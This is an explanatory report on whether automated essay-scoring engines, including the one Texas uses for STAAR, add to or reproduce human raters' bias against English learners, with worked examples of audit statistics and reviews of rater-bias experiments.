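# Does automated scoring of student writing add bias against English learners, or reproduce the bias of human raters?

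## How machines score student writing, and what counts as bias

In automated scoring, a computer program called a scoring engine scores student writing. Testing organizations use engines on school tests, university admission tests and English tests for people who grew up with another language. Developers train most engines to predict the scores that human raters gave to earlier essays, and they also use human scores to check the engines' accuracy. English learners are students who are still acquiring English. If raters score their writing unfairly, an engine trained on those scores can reproduce the bias. An engine can also make errors in scoring their writing that no rater would make.

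### From an essay to a human score

A seventh grader taking STAAR, Texas's standardized tests, might type an essay about a reading passage. The rubric, or written scoring guide, allows up to 3 points for the development and organization of ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as grammar and spelling. Committees of educators have already picked "anchor" essays that exemplify each score. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), raters study these essays, practice on others and must pass a qualifying set before they score any that count.

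Two raters then score the essay independently. Suppose one gives 2 for ideas and the other gives 3. Because the scores are only one point apart, both stand, and the student receives their sum, 5 out of 6. If the second rater had given 0, an expert would have scored the essay, and that score would have counted double. Raters score conventions the same way, except that an essay with 0 for ideas automatically gets 0 for conventions.

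Human raters often disagree even after training. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, shows that two raters gave the same score for ideas on between 60% and 69% of essays, depending on the grade. Most of this disagreement is noise, which raises scores about as often as it lowers them. Bias is a tendency to score one group too high or too low, and researchers have to test for it separately from disagreement, in both human raters and machines.

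### Three kinds of engine

A feature-based engine counts properties of the text and weights them. In its simplest form it is a regression equation:

predicted score = a + b × (essay length) + c × (grammar errors per 100 words) + …

The developer gives the computer essays that humans have scored. The computer finds the weights that bring its predictions closest to the human scores, then applies those weights to new essays.

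The Texas engine, from the testing company Cambium Assessment, measures features such as syntax, spelling, paragraphing and sentence variety, along with features of meaning. Its developers started with 3,000 answers that humans had scored in two rounds, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). For the spring 2024 tests, they retrained it on answers from the live exam, using 2,515 to 8,144 essays per essay question. They fitted the models on 70% of the answers, used 15% to combine them, and tested the result on the remaining 15%. Each essay score comes from two models, one fitted to the first rater's scores and one to the second's. Each model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the program reports the most probable sum of the two scores.

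Such an engine can become unfair in two ways. If raters lower the ideas score for missing articles ("she went to store"), although the rubric counts grammar only under conventions, the regression will also penalize missing articles, because they predict lower human scores. Even if the raters are fair, the engine can introduce bias by giving heavy weight to length, because long essays usually have better-developed ideas. An English learner who makes a good argument in few words will then get a lower score from the engine than from the raters.

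A fine-tuned model begins as a language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict words. The developer adds a final layer that outputs a score, runs human-scored essays through the network, and adjusts its weights slightly after each batch to reduce the gap between its scores and the human ones. The model can still become unfair in the same two ways, but it is harder to tell which has happened because nobody chooses the features and there is no short list of weights to inspect.

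A prompted model is a general chatbot model that is given the rubric, the essay and an instruction to return a score, sometimes with a few scored examples. It has not been trained on human scores for the task, so it cannot have learned the habits of that test's raters. But its scores still reflect any tendencies left by its general training, and because it was not trained on those raters' scores, it may score more harshly or more generously than they do.

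### Who counts as an English learner

In US schools, "English learner" is an official status. Typically, a family reports that it speaks another language at home, the school tests the child's English, and a child who scores below a cut-off gets the status. English learners take an English-proficiency test each year and keep the status until they meet the state's exit standard. Texas calls these students "emergent bilingual."

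Because the exit rule keeps moving the most proficient students out of the English learner group, those who remain will on average write weaker English than their classmates, even if every score is fair. Students who leave the group still write in a second language but are then counted among the other students.

Studies of international tests usually group people by first language instead. Their "second-language writers" include adults applying to graduate school, some of whom write better English than many native speakers. In the wider sense, "English learner" can mean a nine-year-old born in Houston who speaks Spanish at home or a 25-year-old engineer in Shanghai. There is no particular reason to expect a scoring engine to make the same mistakes on both writers' essays.

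### Two measures of agreement

Most studies compare machine and human scores with two statistics.

Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between two sets of scores, corrected for chance. For example, if humans score five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and an engine scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, the squared differences are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, which average 0.8. Pairing every human score with every machine score gives the disagreement expected by chance, an average squared difference of 3.2 across 25 pairs. Kappa is 1 − 0.8/3.2, or 0.75. If the engine instead gave 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, its scores would still total two points less than the human scores, but kappa would be 0.875, because squaring gives one two-point difference more weight than two one-point differences. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

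The standardized mean difference measures how much higher or lower machine scores are than human scores, on average. It is the average machine score minus the average human score, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. In the example, the machine averages 2.6, the humans average 3.0, and the pooled standard deviation is about 1.38, so the result is −0.4/1.38, or −0.29. The result is the same for both versions of the engine.

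Kappa and the standardized mean difference are not much use for judging fairness unless they are computed separately for each group. Suppose the engine gives the five essays 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, which is one point below the human score on the second essay and one point above it on the fourth. Across all five essays, kappa is 0.92 and the standardized mean difference is exactly zero, which looks excellent. But if an English learner wrote the second essay and a native speaker wrote the fourth, the engine's errors favor the native speaker.

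### Three meanings of "bias"

People use the word "bias" for at least three different findings.

English learners average lower scores than other students. Schools define the group by its limited English proficiency, so this score gap is expected on a test of written English. It does not show whether the scoring is biased.

Bias can also mean that English learners as a group receive lower scores than other students for equally good work. This is the ordinary meaning of unfairness, and it depends on the construct, the ability that the test is supposed to measure. For example, grammar errors should lower a conventions score, but they should not lower the science score of a student who has explained the experiment correctly.

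The last is a machine score that differs from the human score for the same essay. This difference is by far the easiest to compute, which is probably why it is used so often, but it is evidence of unfairness only to the extent that the human score was right.

Suppose English learners and their classmates write equally good essays, worth 3.0 on average, but human raters give the classmates 3.0 and the English learners 2.6. Three scoring engines all give the classmates 3.0. The first gives the English learners 2.6, which repeats the raters' unfairness. The second gives them 2.3, which adds to it, and the third gives them 2.9, which removes most of it. A check against the human scores alone would show no error in the first engine and an error of 0.3 points in the third, even though the third is the fairest.

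To tell whether an engine repeats, adds or removes unfairness, researchers need evidence of what the essays deserved, beyond the scores the engine was built to predict. Formal tests for added bias differ mainly in where they get that evidence.

### What is at stake in Texas

Texas began using its scoring engine in December 2023. In spring 2024 the state scored about 9.7 million written answers on its STAAR reading and writing tests, and for roughly 72% of them the engine's score was final. Human raters decided the rest: a random tenth, the answers on which the engine was least likely to match a human, and some with unusual features. STAAR results affect the A–F ratings of schools and districts, and low ratings can lead to a state takeover. The Texas Tribune has reported that the engine also scores parts of TELPAS, the state's English-proficiency test, so it scores English learners on two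 tests. Only the Spanish-language version of STAAR is scored entirely by human raters.

Schools can ask for a human to rescore an answer, and more and more of them do. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, counted 2,758 requests on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had given 58% of those scores in the first place, and humans had given the other 42%. (A separate state review raised the scores of about 27,200 students in September 2026, but it concerned very short typed answers that the engine never scored, as Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, explained.)

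Schools choose which answers to send back for rescoring, so the 13,300 corrections are not enough to show that machines mark too low. Under the rules in the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, a district pays $50 for each rescore that brings no improvement, which gives it a reason to pick answers that look underscored. Dallas sent back thousands of tests, and about one-third of them received higher scores, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. When districts pick answers this way, any noisy scoring method, human or machine, will produce many increases.

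The 58% is also hard to interpret. It is lower than the engine's share of all final scores in 2024, but that does not show that the machine did better than the humans, because humans get the borderline answers, where a second reader is most likely to disagree with the first. In The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026), David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, called the rescoring results a cause for concern but not decisive evidence that automated scoring lowers scores. The totals also do not separate English learners from other students.

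Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has also sent essays for rescoring without a request when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level. Schools no longer choose which of these essays are rescored, but the selection still depends on students' scores.

The random tenth is much better evidence because chance alone determined which answers were in it. In spring 2024 it contained 917,312 answers, 217,026 of them by emergent bilingual students. The Texas Education Agency subtracts machine scores from human scores. With the sign reversed to match the definition above, the standardized mean difference for these students' essays was +0.01 for conventions and +0.04 for ideas. The engine scored their essays very slightly higher than the raters did, by less than a tenth of a point on the six-point ideas scale. For all students together, the average over the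 eight essay questions was about −0.01 for conventions and +0.03 for ideas. Kappa for emergent bilingual students was 0.82 for conventions and 0.87 for ideas, well above the agency's minimum of 0.70.

Individual questions varied more. On the essays from third grade to the first high school English exam, the difference for emergent bilingual students ranged from −0.08 to +0.10, within the agency's limit of ±0.15. One short-answer question on the second high school English exam failed a different check. Human raters agreed with each other on 83.6% of emergent bilingual students' answers, but the engine matched the human score on 77.8%. The engine also scored these students 0.06 standard deviations lower than the raters did, compared with 0.03 for white students.

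On the whole, these numbers suggest that the engine reproduces human scores about as well for emergent bilingual students as for others. They may slightly overstate the agreement, since about 17% of the essays in the random sample had also been used to retrain or check the engine. A larger problem is that the comparison leaves out essays that triggered an automatic rule. About one essay in ten got a zero this way with no human reading, mostly because it had eight words or fewer or because at least 80% of it matched the passage or the instructions. Beginners in English may well write a disproportionate share of these essays, and any mistakes the rules make in scoring them would not appear in the group figures.

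Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024) describes an earlier study in which the state ran human-scored answers from spring 2023 through the engine. The engine matched the human scores at least as often as human raters matched each other. The spring 2024 study is the most recent one on the engine in the list of reports accompanying the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest*. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature proposed allowing automated scoring only if, among other conditions, the training samples included emergent bilingual students' answers. This would help if the engine misjudges these students because its training samples contained little of their writing. It would not correct unfair human scores, and an engine trained on a more representative sample of those scores would reproduce the unfairness more closely.

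## Which comparison would show that the machine added bias

The random sample in Texas showed that the engine and the human raters gave English learners almost the same average scores. Many audits of scoring engines make only this comparison. But researchers can also compare the score gaps between groups, or compare the engine's scores with state test results, the student's work on other tasks, a second human rater's scores, or the human score for each essay. They can reach opposite conclusions about the same engine depending on which comparison they use.

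### Three engines and one set of biased raters

The usual limits come from a 2012 framework by David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the testing organization ETS. An engine should reach a kappa or correlation of at least 0.70 with human scores, and its agreement with a human should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. The standardized mean difference should stay under 0.15 for all students together. The limit for each subgroup is stricter, at 0.10, as Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey note in their chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023).

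Suppose essays by English learners deserve an average score of 3.4 and essays by other students deserve 4.0, on a scale with a standard deviation of one point. Human raters score the other students correctly but score the learners 0.2 points too low, so the learners average 3.2. Three engines also score the other students correctly. The first engine gives the learners an average of 3.2, the second 3.1, and the third the correct 3.4.

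The engine that gives 3.2 passes a check against the human scores, although it repeats the raters' unfairness in full. The engine that gives 3.1 adds bias and rightly fails, because it scores 0.10 below the raters. The engine that gives 3.4 is correct, but it fails by a wider margin because it scores 0.20 above them. With a limit of 0.15, which Texas uses for its student groups, the audit passes the engine that added bias and flags only the correct one.

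The direction of the difference between machine and human scores helps a little. If an auditor knows that the raters do not favor learners, a machine score below the human score is too low, whether the raters were fair or harsh. A machine score above the human score could correct a harsh rating or introduce a new error, and the auditor cannot tell which from human scores alone.

### Comparing the gaps between groups

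The simplest baseline is the human score gap. In the example it is 0.8, and the engines' gaps are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. An auditor can calculate these from published averages without seeing the essays. The comparison also leaves out errors that affect everyone equally. If an engine adds 0.1 to every score, the standardized mean difference for learners will be 0.1, but the gap will not change.

If the gap between English learners and other students is wider in the machine scores than in the human scores, the engine lowers learners' relative scores more than the raters do. An equal gap shows very little about how the engine scores individual students. An engine that did not use the essays and gave every learner 3.2 and every other student 4.0 would reproduce the human gap, but it would be grossly unfair to the best writers among the learners.

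A score gap between first-language groups is not in itself evidence of bias, because the groups may differ in English proficiency. In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) accept the advantage that people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have on an English test, because it is relevant to understanding English. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) attributes the score differences between first-language groups in a collection of TOEFL essays to real differences in proficiency.

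### An outside measure

To find out whether the raters themselves are unfair, researchers need an external criterion that the raters did not produce, such as a multiple-choice state reading test. They can then compare the essay scores of learners and other students who have the same state test score, once using the human scores and once using the machine scores. In the three-engine example, a perfect criterion would show that, among students of equal ability, the raters give learners 0.2 less than other students, the engine that averages 3.1 gives them 0.3 less, and the engine that averages 3.4 gives them the same.

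No real criterion is perfect. A reading test does not measure writing, and a student who is new to English may well read better than she writes. Her essay score will then be low for her reading score even if the scoring is fair. A reading test in English can also understate what learners know, which would make harsh essay scoring look acceptable. These problems affect human and machine scores in much the same way, so they make it harder to tell how unfair the raters are than how far the engine departs from them. The 2012 framework recommends checking whether machine scores predict an external criterion equally well for each group, but it sets no numerical limit.

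### Other tasks by the same student

Most tests contain several tasks, so researchers can compare students' scores on one task with their scores on the rest of the test. If English learners do worse on a task than other students with the same total score, the task shows differential item functioning.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is a common method for tasks marked right or wrong. The researcher sorts students into bands by total score. Suppose 50 of 100 English learners and 60 of 100 other students in one band get the task right. The odds of a right answer are 50 to 50, or 1, for the learners and 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the other students. Dividing the other students' odds by the learners' gives an odds ratio of 1.5. The procedure combines the results from all the bands and tests whether the combined ratio differs from 1.

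The difference may come from the task rather than the scoring. An essay question about baseball would be harder for many recent immigrants no matter who scored it. Researchers can check by running the same analysis on the human scores and the machine scores. If the difference appears only in the machine scores, the scoring engine is the likely cause.

The method fails when the same bias affects every task. If one engine scores the whole test and gives English learners 0.2 points too few on each task, their totals fall too, and no single task stands out. The method works best when most of the other tasks are multiple choice. *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (2022) applied a related method to an engine for spoken English and found no significant difference by gender or race. That preliminary result covers one question and provides little evidence about bias by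 first language.

### A second human rater

We can't reasonably expect an engine to agree with a rater more often than another rater does. According to Johnson and McCaffrey, PARCC, a set of school tests that several US states shared, required exact agreement between engine and human to be less than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two humans. On the Texas question that failed for emergent bilingual students, the gap was 5.8 points.

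Agreement rates can also reveal unfairness that averages conceal. An engine might overscore half of the English learners' essays and underscore the other half, leaving the average unchanged but many scores wrong. *FairTree* (2026) describes an audit method, with essay scoring among its examples, that tests whether the sizes of a model's errors have the same distribution in every group.

However, two raters who have studied the same rubric and anchor essays can share a bias. In the three-engine example, both raters would give learners 3.2 on average, and their agreement would not reveal the missing 0.2. The baseline also becomes easier to meet if raters disagree unusually often about learners' essays, so an inaccurate engine could pass.

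### Why matching on the human score goes wrong

In a matched comparison, a researcher takes every essay that a human scored 3 and checks whether the engine gives the English learners' essays lower scores than the other students' essays. Studies of American school essays and of TOEFL essays have used this test. It is less direct than it looks, because a human score of 3 does not mean the same thing in both groups, even when the raters are perfectly fair.

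Any single human score is partly luck. Suppose the raters are fair this time, and the other students' true average is 4.0 and the English learners' is 3.2. Among the other students, a 3 is well below average, so many of the students who get one wrote a somewhat better essay but had a harsh rater. Among the learners, a 3 is close to average, so fewer of the 3s are due to a harsh rater. The other students' 3s are therefore better essays, on average, than the learners' 3s. A harsh rater doesn't affect the engine's score, so the engine scores the other students' 3s higher. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean, and here each group regresses toward its own mean.

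The size of the effect is easy to work out. Assume that within each group the machine and human scores have the same spread and correlate at r. Then:

expected machine score = group average + r × (human score − group average)

If r is 0.75, another student with a human score of 3 can expect 4.0 + 0.75 × (3 − 4.0), or 3.25, from the engine. A learner with a 3 can expect 3.2 + 0.75 × (3 − 3.2), or 3.05. The engine appears to underscore learners by 0.2, although it gives both groups exactly the averages that the raters gave them. The difference is the same at every human score:

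apparent underscoring = (1 − r) × human score gap

This formula applies when developers have stretched the machine scores to match the spread of the human scores. A regression model's raw predictions lie closer to the average, with only r times the spread of the human scores, so for these the apparent underscoring is (1 − r²) × the gap. With a gap of 0.8, that is 0.35 if r is 0.75, and 0.2 if r² is 0.75. An auditor has to know which kind of score the engine reports. The correlation also tends to be lower in a group whose scores cover a narrow range, so the effect can differ between groups.

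The matched result is an illusion, as two checks show. First, if students are matched on machine scores instead of human scores, the same arithmetic gives English learners human scores 0.2 lower than other students', so the engine seems to favor learners. Second, if a human rater replaces the engine, and two fair raters correlate at 0.75 within each group, the second rater will also seem to underscore learners by 0.2. A researcher with two human scores for each essay can measure the second rater's difference, and only a larger difference for the engine is a reason to suspect it.

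### Two checks that conflict

A developer could remove the apparent underscoring by raising the learners' machine scores, but then the engine would fail the check on group averages. With equal spreads, the two results are linked:

apparent underscoring at the same human score + narrowing of the gap = (1 − r) × human score gap

In the example, the right side is 0.2. Both terms on the left can be zero only if the engine's scores correlate perfectly with the raters' or the two groups have the same average.

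*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) demonstrated this conflict with data from a test of spoken English. The data consisted of 26,710 answers from 4,452 people, with equal numbers of native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Human raters had scored the answers from 1 to 4. German speakers averaged 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29.

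The researchers first simulated engines whose behavior they knew in advance. One added random noise to each human score and had no information about first language. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83, but they were 0.13 standard deviations lower than the raters' scores for German speakers and 0.11 higher for Japanese speakers. Both differences exceed the 0.10 limit, and the formula predicts both. For example, German speakers' human average was about 0.78 standard deviations above the overall average, and 0.78 × (1 − 0.83) is 0.13. When the researchers used a sample in which every group had the same distribution of human scores, the differences fell below 0.02.

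Another simulated engine ignored the answer and scored speakers using only their native country and the country where they took the test. On one measure it was the fairest of the four simulated engines, because first language explained 0.2% of the variation in the difference between machine and human scores, compared with 5.8% for the engine with random noise. But once the researchers took the human score into account, first language explained 20.7% of the variation for the country-based engine and had no significant effect for the random-noise engine.

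They then tested three versions of a real speech-scoring engine. The last two columns of the table show the share of the variation in the machine's errors that first language explained.

| Version of the engine | Correlation with human scores | Overall | At the same human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with 77 features | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate model for each first language | 0.72 | not significant | 13.5% |
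| One model with the 34 features least related to first language | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Training a separate model for each language brought the group averages into line with the raters' but more than doubled the difference between groups in machine scores for essays with the same human score. Removing 43 features had the opposite effect on both measures and made the model somewhat less accurate. For German speakers, even the direction of the difference depended on the measure. The 77-feature model scored them 0.11 points too low overall relative to Spanish speakers, but 0.16 points too high when essays had the same human score.

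The figures in the last column probably exaggerate the engine's bias. Loukina and colleagues treated the human scores as a gold standard, but two raters correlated at only 0.66. With that much random error in the human scores, regression toward the mean would make high-scoring groups look overscored and low-scoring groups look underscored. The results roughly fit this pattern. German speakers, who had the highest human average, seemed to gain the most, and Japanese speakers, who had the lowest, seemed to lose the most, at 0.33 points below Spanish speakers. The simulated engine with random noise avoided this problem because the researchers built its scores from the recorded human scores, including their random error, whereas a real engine bases its scores only on the answer.

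The authors do not consider any one definition of fairness more important in principle, but they say that an engine that gives different scores to equally proficient speakers of different languages would be unacceptable for a high-stakes international test. Results for one engine may not hold for another. *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (Litman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied three definitions of fairness to feature-based, neural and hybrid engines that scored elementary students' writing. The engines differed in their biases by gender, race and socioeconomic status.

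### Taking the luck out of the human score

A better comparison would match students on what psychometricians call the "true score," the average score they would get from a very large number of raters, because luck cancels out in that average. Nobody can observe the true score directly, but if two raters score even a small share of the essays, researchers can estimate how much of the variation in single scores is noise and correct for it.

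Johnson and McCaffrey discuss two standards that use the true score. Under "separation," students with the same true score get the same machine scores on average, regardless of group. Under "sufficiency," students with the same machine score have the same true scores on average, regardless of group. Separation is closer to what most people mean by fair scoring, because it requires equally good essays to get equal scores on average. The standardized mean difference does not test separation, since it can be large when an engine meets that standard and zero when an engine violates it.

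One of their tests regresses the machine score on the human score and the student's group. Before calculating the slope, the researcher subtracts the estimated rater noise from the variance of the human scores. In the matched example above, the uncorrected slope is 0.75. If two raters' scores also correlate at 0.75, noise makes up a quarter of the variance, and the corrected slope is 0.75/0.75 = 1. The apparent underscoring is then 0.8 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.

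Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, proposed a different correction. They match students on a combination of the human and machine scores, weighted to keep all the information the two scores give about the true score. If the rater and the engine use the same scale and are equally noisy, this combination is equivalent to the average of the two scores. Among students with the same average, only chance should determine which score is higher. If the machine score is lower than the human score more often for English learners than for other students, the engine is treating them differently from the way the raters do.

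Johnson and McCaffrey applied their own tests to three reading questions for middle school students. They used a simple engine that scored answers only by which pairs of characters appeared in them. On two questions, the differences between racial groups were small. On the third, a four-point question with about 16,200 answers, Asian students received machine scores about 0.22 points higher than American Indian and Alaska Native students with the same true score. Four of the five character pairs that contributed most to this advantage came from words in the question, such as "two" and "persuasive," which Asian students repeated more often. English learners may also repeat words from a question more or less often than their classmates do, so an engine like this could add bias for or against them.

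The researchers then retrained the engine with a penalty for differences between groups. A strong enough penalty removed most of the unfairness and reduced accuracy only slightly, though the engine was not very accurate to begin with. They suggested that it might be best not to use automated scoring for that question.

All of these tests assume that the human ratings are fair, though the term "true score" tends to obscure this. Averaging over many raters removes random error but leaves any bias the raters share. In the three-engine example, the learners' average "true score" is 3.2, even though their essays deserve 3.4. The corrected tests would still find no bias in the engine that gives 3.2 and would flag the one that gives 3.4.

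### When the group is small

English learners are often a small part of an audit sample, and speakers of any one first language an even smaller part. Suppose an auditor has 40 essays from one group, and the differences between machine and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a scale where the scores have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average difference is 0.6/√40, or about 0.09. An engine that added no bias would exceed the 0.10 limit by chance more than a quarter of the time.

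*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test that is robust to small samples. It combines empirical Bayes estimation with loss functions, as Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (2000) did to flag test questions with differential item functioning. Empirical Bayes uses the results for all the questions to estimate how large the differences usually are, then pulls uncertain results toward the typical value. A loss function sets how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a real bias is three times as bad as a false alarm, an auditor should flag a question whenever the probability of bias is above one in four.

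Zwick and colleagues found that their rule worked better than the usual way of classifying questions, especially in small samples. The rule produces fewer false alarms, but if an engine is biased against one small group and fair to the rest, pulling that group's result toward the typical value will make the bias look smaller than it is.

### What an audit against human scores will miss

Few audits use these methods. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of the field, found that researchers typically report only the standardized mean difference for each group. According to Johnson and McCaffrey, this was also the only fairness check required in a competition to score answers to questions from NAEP, the US national school assessment.

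In *Machines Imitating Humans*, Nesbitt and Quesen give advice on audits from WestEd, a US education research organization. They recommend including extra essays from small groups, reporting statistics separately for each group, and flagging standardized mean differences above 0.10. When a group is flagged, auditors should check agreement at each score point and publish all the results. They also recommend that the papers used to train and monitor human scorers include work by multilingual learners. They acknowledge that the evaluation falls short if the human scorers were biased.

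Such an audit can find a real difference but will not explain it. Madnani and colleagues point out that an engine may leave out part of the skill being tested that human raters can judge. If English learners are strong on that part, for example because they argue well in simple sentences, the engine will score them too low even though every feature it measures is fair.

The case for using human scores as the baseline depends on how well testing programs select, train and monitor their raters. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* concedes that trust in these procedures rests partly on faith. Johnson and McCaffrey say that anyone using their tests on a scoring engine must first evaluate whether the human raters are fair.

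## How human raters score English learners' writing

The evidence is mixed on whether human raters are prejudiced against English learners, a bias that many people worry scoring engines reproduce. Some studies find that raters penalize second-language errors, while others find that raters are lenient about them. In two experiments, teachers gave higher grades when they believed the writer came from abroad.

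### The same essay with different errors

Researchers can test how raters react to errors by putting different errors into copies of one essay and having people score the copies. The argument and organization stay the same, so any systematic difference in scores must come from the errors.

In *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, Johnson and VanBrackle (2012) ran an experiment within a one-hour essay exam that students at Georgia's public universities had to pass to continue their studies. They took three old essays (one that had failed, one that had passed and one with a high pass), corrected all the surface errors, and made three versions of each with eight errors per version. One version had errors typical of English learners, such as missing articles and wrong prepositions. Another had features of African American English, such as "hisself" for "himself." The third had mistakes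 that speakers of standard English make, such as misspellings and comma splices.

The exam's administrator added the nine essays to the normal online scoring. The raters had graduate training in English, earned $1.25 per essay and did not know about the study. After merging repeat ratings by the same person, the researchers had 358 ratings. The table compares the odds that a rater failed each version. Five of the figures come from the paper, and the 2.1 and the last column were calculated by dividing the paper's other ratios.

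| Original essay | African American English vs. learner errors | African American English vs. standard errors | Learner vs. standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Passed | 7.6 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| High pass | 4.2 | 9.1 | 2.2 |

These are odds ratios, which exaggerate the differences in failure rates. If half the raters failed the version with learner errors, an odds ratio of 4.2 would mean that 81% failed the version with African American English.

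Johnson and VanBrackle conclude that raters are lenient toward learners' errors, but this leniency is clear only in comparison with the raters' harsh treatment of African American English. They report no significant difference between learner errors and standard errors on any of the three essays, and the direction of the difference varies by essay. The two kinds of error may also differ in seriousness. One of the "standard" errors was a sentence ending in a preposition, which many readers would not notice. Nobody scored the corrected essays, so the study cannot show how much the eight learner errors lowered the scores.

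Johnson and VanBrackle suggest that raters do not expect English learners to write like native speakers, but see dialect features as carelessness. They cite Janopoulos (1992), who found that raters were often harder on native speakers because native speakers "should know better." They also review Vann and colleagues (1984) and Roberts and Cimasko (2008), who concluded the opposite, that readers react more negatively to errors typical of second-language writers.

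Readers also treat some learner errors more harshly than others. In a small study by Nairn (2003), English teachers who did not specialize in second-language writing marked as unacceptable 36% of the errors that native speakers also make, 46% of the learner errors that affect the meaning of a whole sentence, and 52% of the learner errors that do not. If this pattern is real, the teachers were reacting partly to how foreign an error looked, since they objected slightly less often to the errors that did more harm to meaning. Researchers have not agreed on which errors readers judge most harshly. James (1977) found that readers judged wrong verb forms more severely than wrong words, whereas a 1982 review by Ludwig found that vocabulary errors combined with grammar mistakes were the most irritating.

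### The same essay under a different name

Raters may also react to who they think the writer is. Rubin and Williams-James (1997) gave 33 graduate teaching assistants in English six papers with planted errors, and rotated the writers' supposed nationalities (American, Danish or Thai) among the papers. The teaching assistants rated the "Thai" papers higher overall than the "American" ones. The best predictor of the "foreign" writers' scores was the number of surface errors the raters noticed, while the "American" writers' scores were more closely related to the raters' marginal comments. So a group can get higher scores on average even when raters pay more attention to its errors.

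Lindsey and Crusan (2011), in *How Faculty Attitudes and Expectations toward Student Nationality Affect Writing Assessment*, adapted this experiment for 87 college teachers from several disciplines. They added about five surface errors per 100 words to six short texts by American students. Each text carried an American, an Asian or a Latin American name, depending on the version of the survey. They report that foreign names raised grades by 0.32 on a four-point scale but lowered ratings of individual qualities, such as clarity and organization, by 0.29.

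Both figures are the average gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names, which would be above zero even if names made no difference. Comparing the American name with the average of the two foreign names gives a smaller advantage for the foreign names, about 0.22 grade points on the text as a whole.

The lower ratings for separate qualities are probably a data error. For example, when the third text appeared under a Chinese name, teachers rated its grammar and mechanics at 3.55 out of 4, the highest such rating in the study. The same teachers gave its grammar and mechanics an average grade of 1.50, the lowest in the study, and 55% of them gave it a D. Across the 18 combinations of text and name, the average rating for overall quality and the average overall grade correlate at about −0.85. Teachers do not normally give their worst grades to the writing they consider best, so the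 simplest explanation is that someone reversed the rating scale when converting the answers to numbers. If so, foreign names tended to raise both ratings and grades.

Even the advantage in grades is uncertain, because Lindsey and Crusan did not test it for statistical significance. The consent form may also have made the teachers more generous, because it said that the study concerned attitudes toward nonnative writers. But teachers in a separate focus group said that they tolerated errors from second-language writers that they would not accept from native speakers.

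Raters on large tests usually do not see names, so they can favor or penalize learners only if the text reveals them as learners, which it does not always do. Lindsey and Crusan showed six teachers four writing samples, all containing some errors typical of learners, and none of the teachers could identify the one by a native speaker. Experiments in which raters see names may therefore be a poor guide to bias in the anonymous scores that developers use to train scoring engines.

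### Raters and writers with different first languages

Most studies of rater severity use essays by real learners. Elder and Davies (1998) hypothesized that bias grows with the distance between the writer's first language and English, so it would be larger for Japanese speakers than for Spanish speakers. Hamp-Lyons and Davies (2008) looked for this effect in essays from the Michigan English Language Assessment Battery, a proficiency test, as did Johnson and Lim (2009) in *The influence of rater language background on writing performance assessment*. In *Writing Task Performance and First Language Background on an ESL Placement Exam*, Eskin (2023) describes their results as inconclusive.

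Eskin studied the scores of 208 adults on a placement test at a language program in New York. Each person wrote a customer review and an argumentative essay, and two of nine trained raters scored each text from 0 to 5 for content, organization and language. Eskin used a statistical model called many-facet Rasch measurement, which estimates the odds of getting a particular score rather than the one below it:

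log odds = writer's ability − rater's severity − task difficulty − criterion difficulty − difficulty of reaching that score

The model puts all these quantities on one scale. Researchers can then check for bias by seeing whether a group did better or worse on a task than the model predicts. Eskin compared 50 Spanish speakers with 47 Japanese speakers. The Japanese speakers scored lower than predicted on the customer review, especially in organization, and higher than predicted on the argumentative essay.

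This result is less dramatic than it sounds because the model estimates each writer's ability from the same two tasks. If a group does worse than expected on one task, it will tend to do better than expected on the other. The difference may also come from the writers, who may have had more practice with one kind of writing. Like the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, the model does not detect a bias that affects every task.

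Raters' first language seems to affect what they pay attention to. In *Genre and Rater Variation in IELTS Writing Assessment*, Shoghi, Bahrami and Mahshanian (2025) had 11 native English speakers and 11 native Persian speakers score 150 essays by advanced learners in Iran. All the raters had experience with IELTS, an international English test, and had passed a training program that required close agreement. The English speakers were still stricter about organization in argumentative essays, and the Persian speakers were more sensitive to grammar. Plakans and Lee (2025), in *Fairness, justice, and criticality*, a review of research on second-language writing assessment, report that Marefat and Heydari (2016) found much the same in another study of Iranian students' essays.

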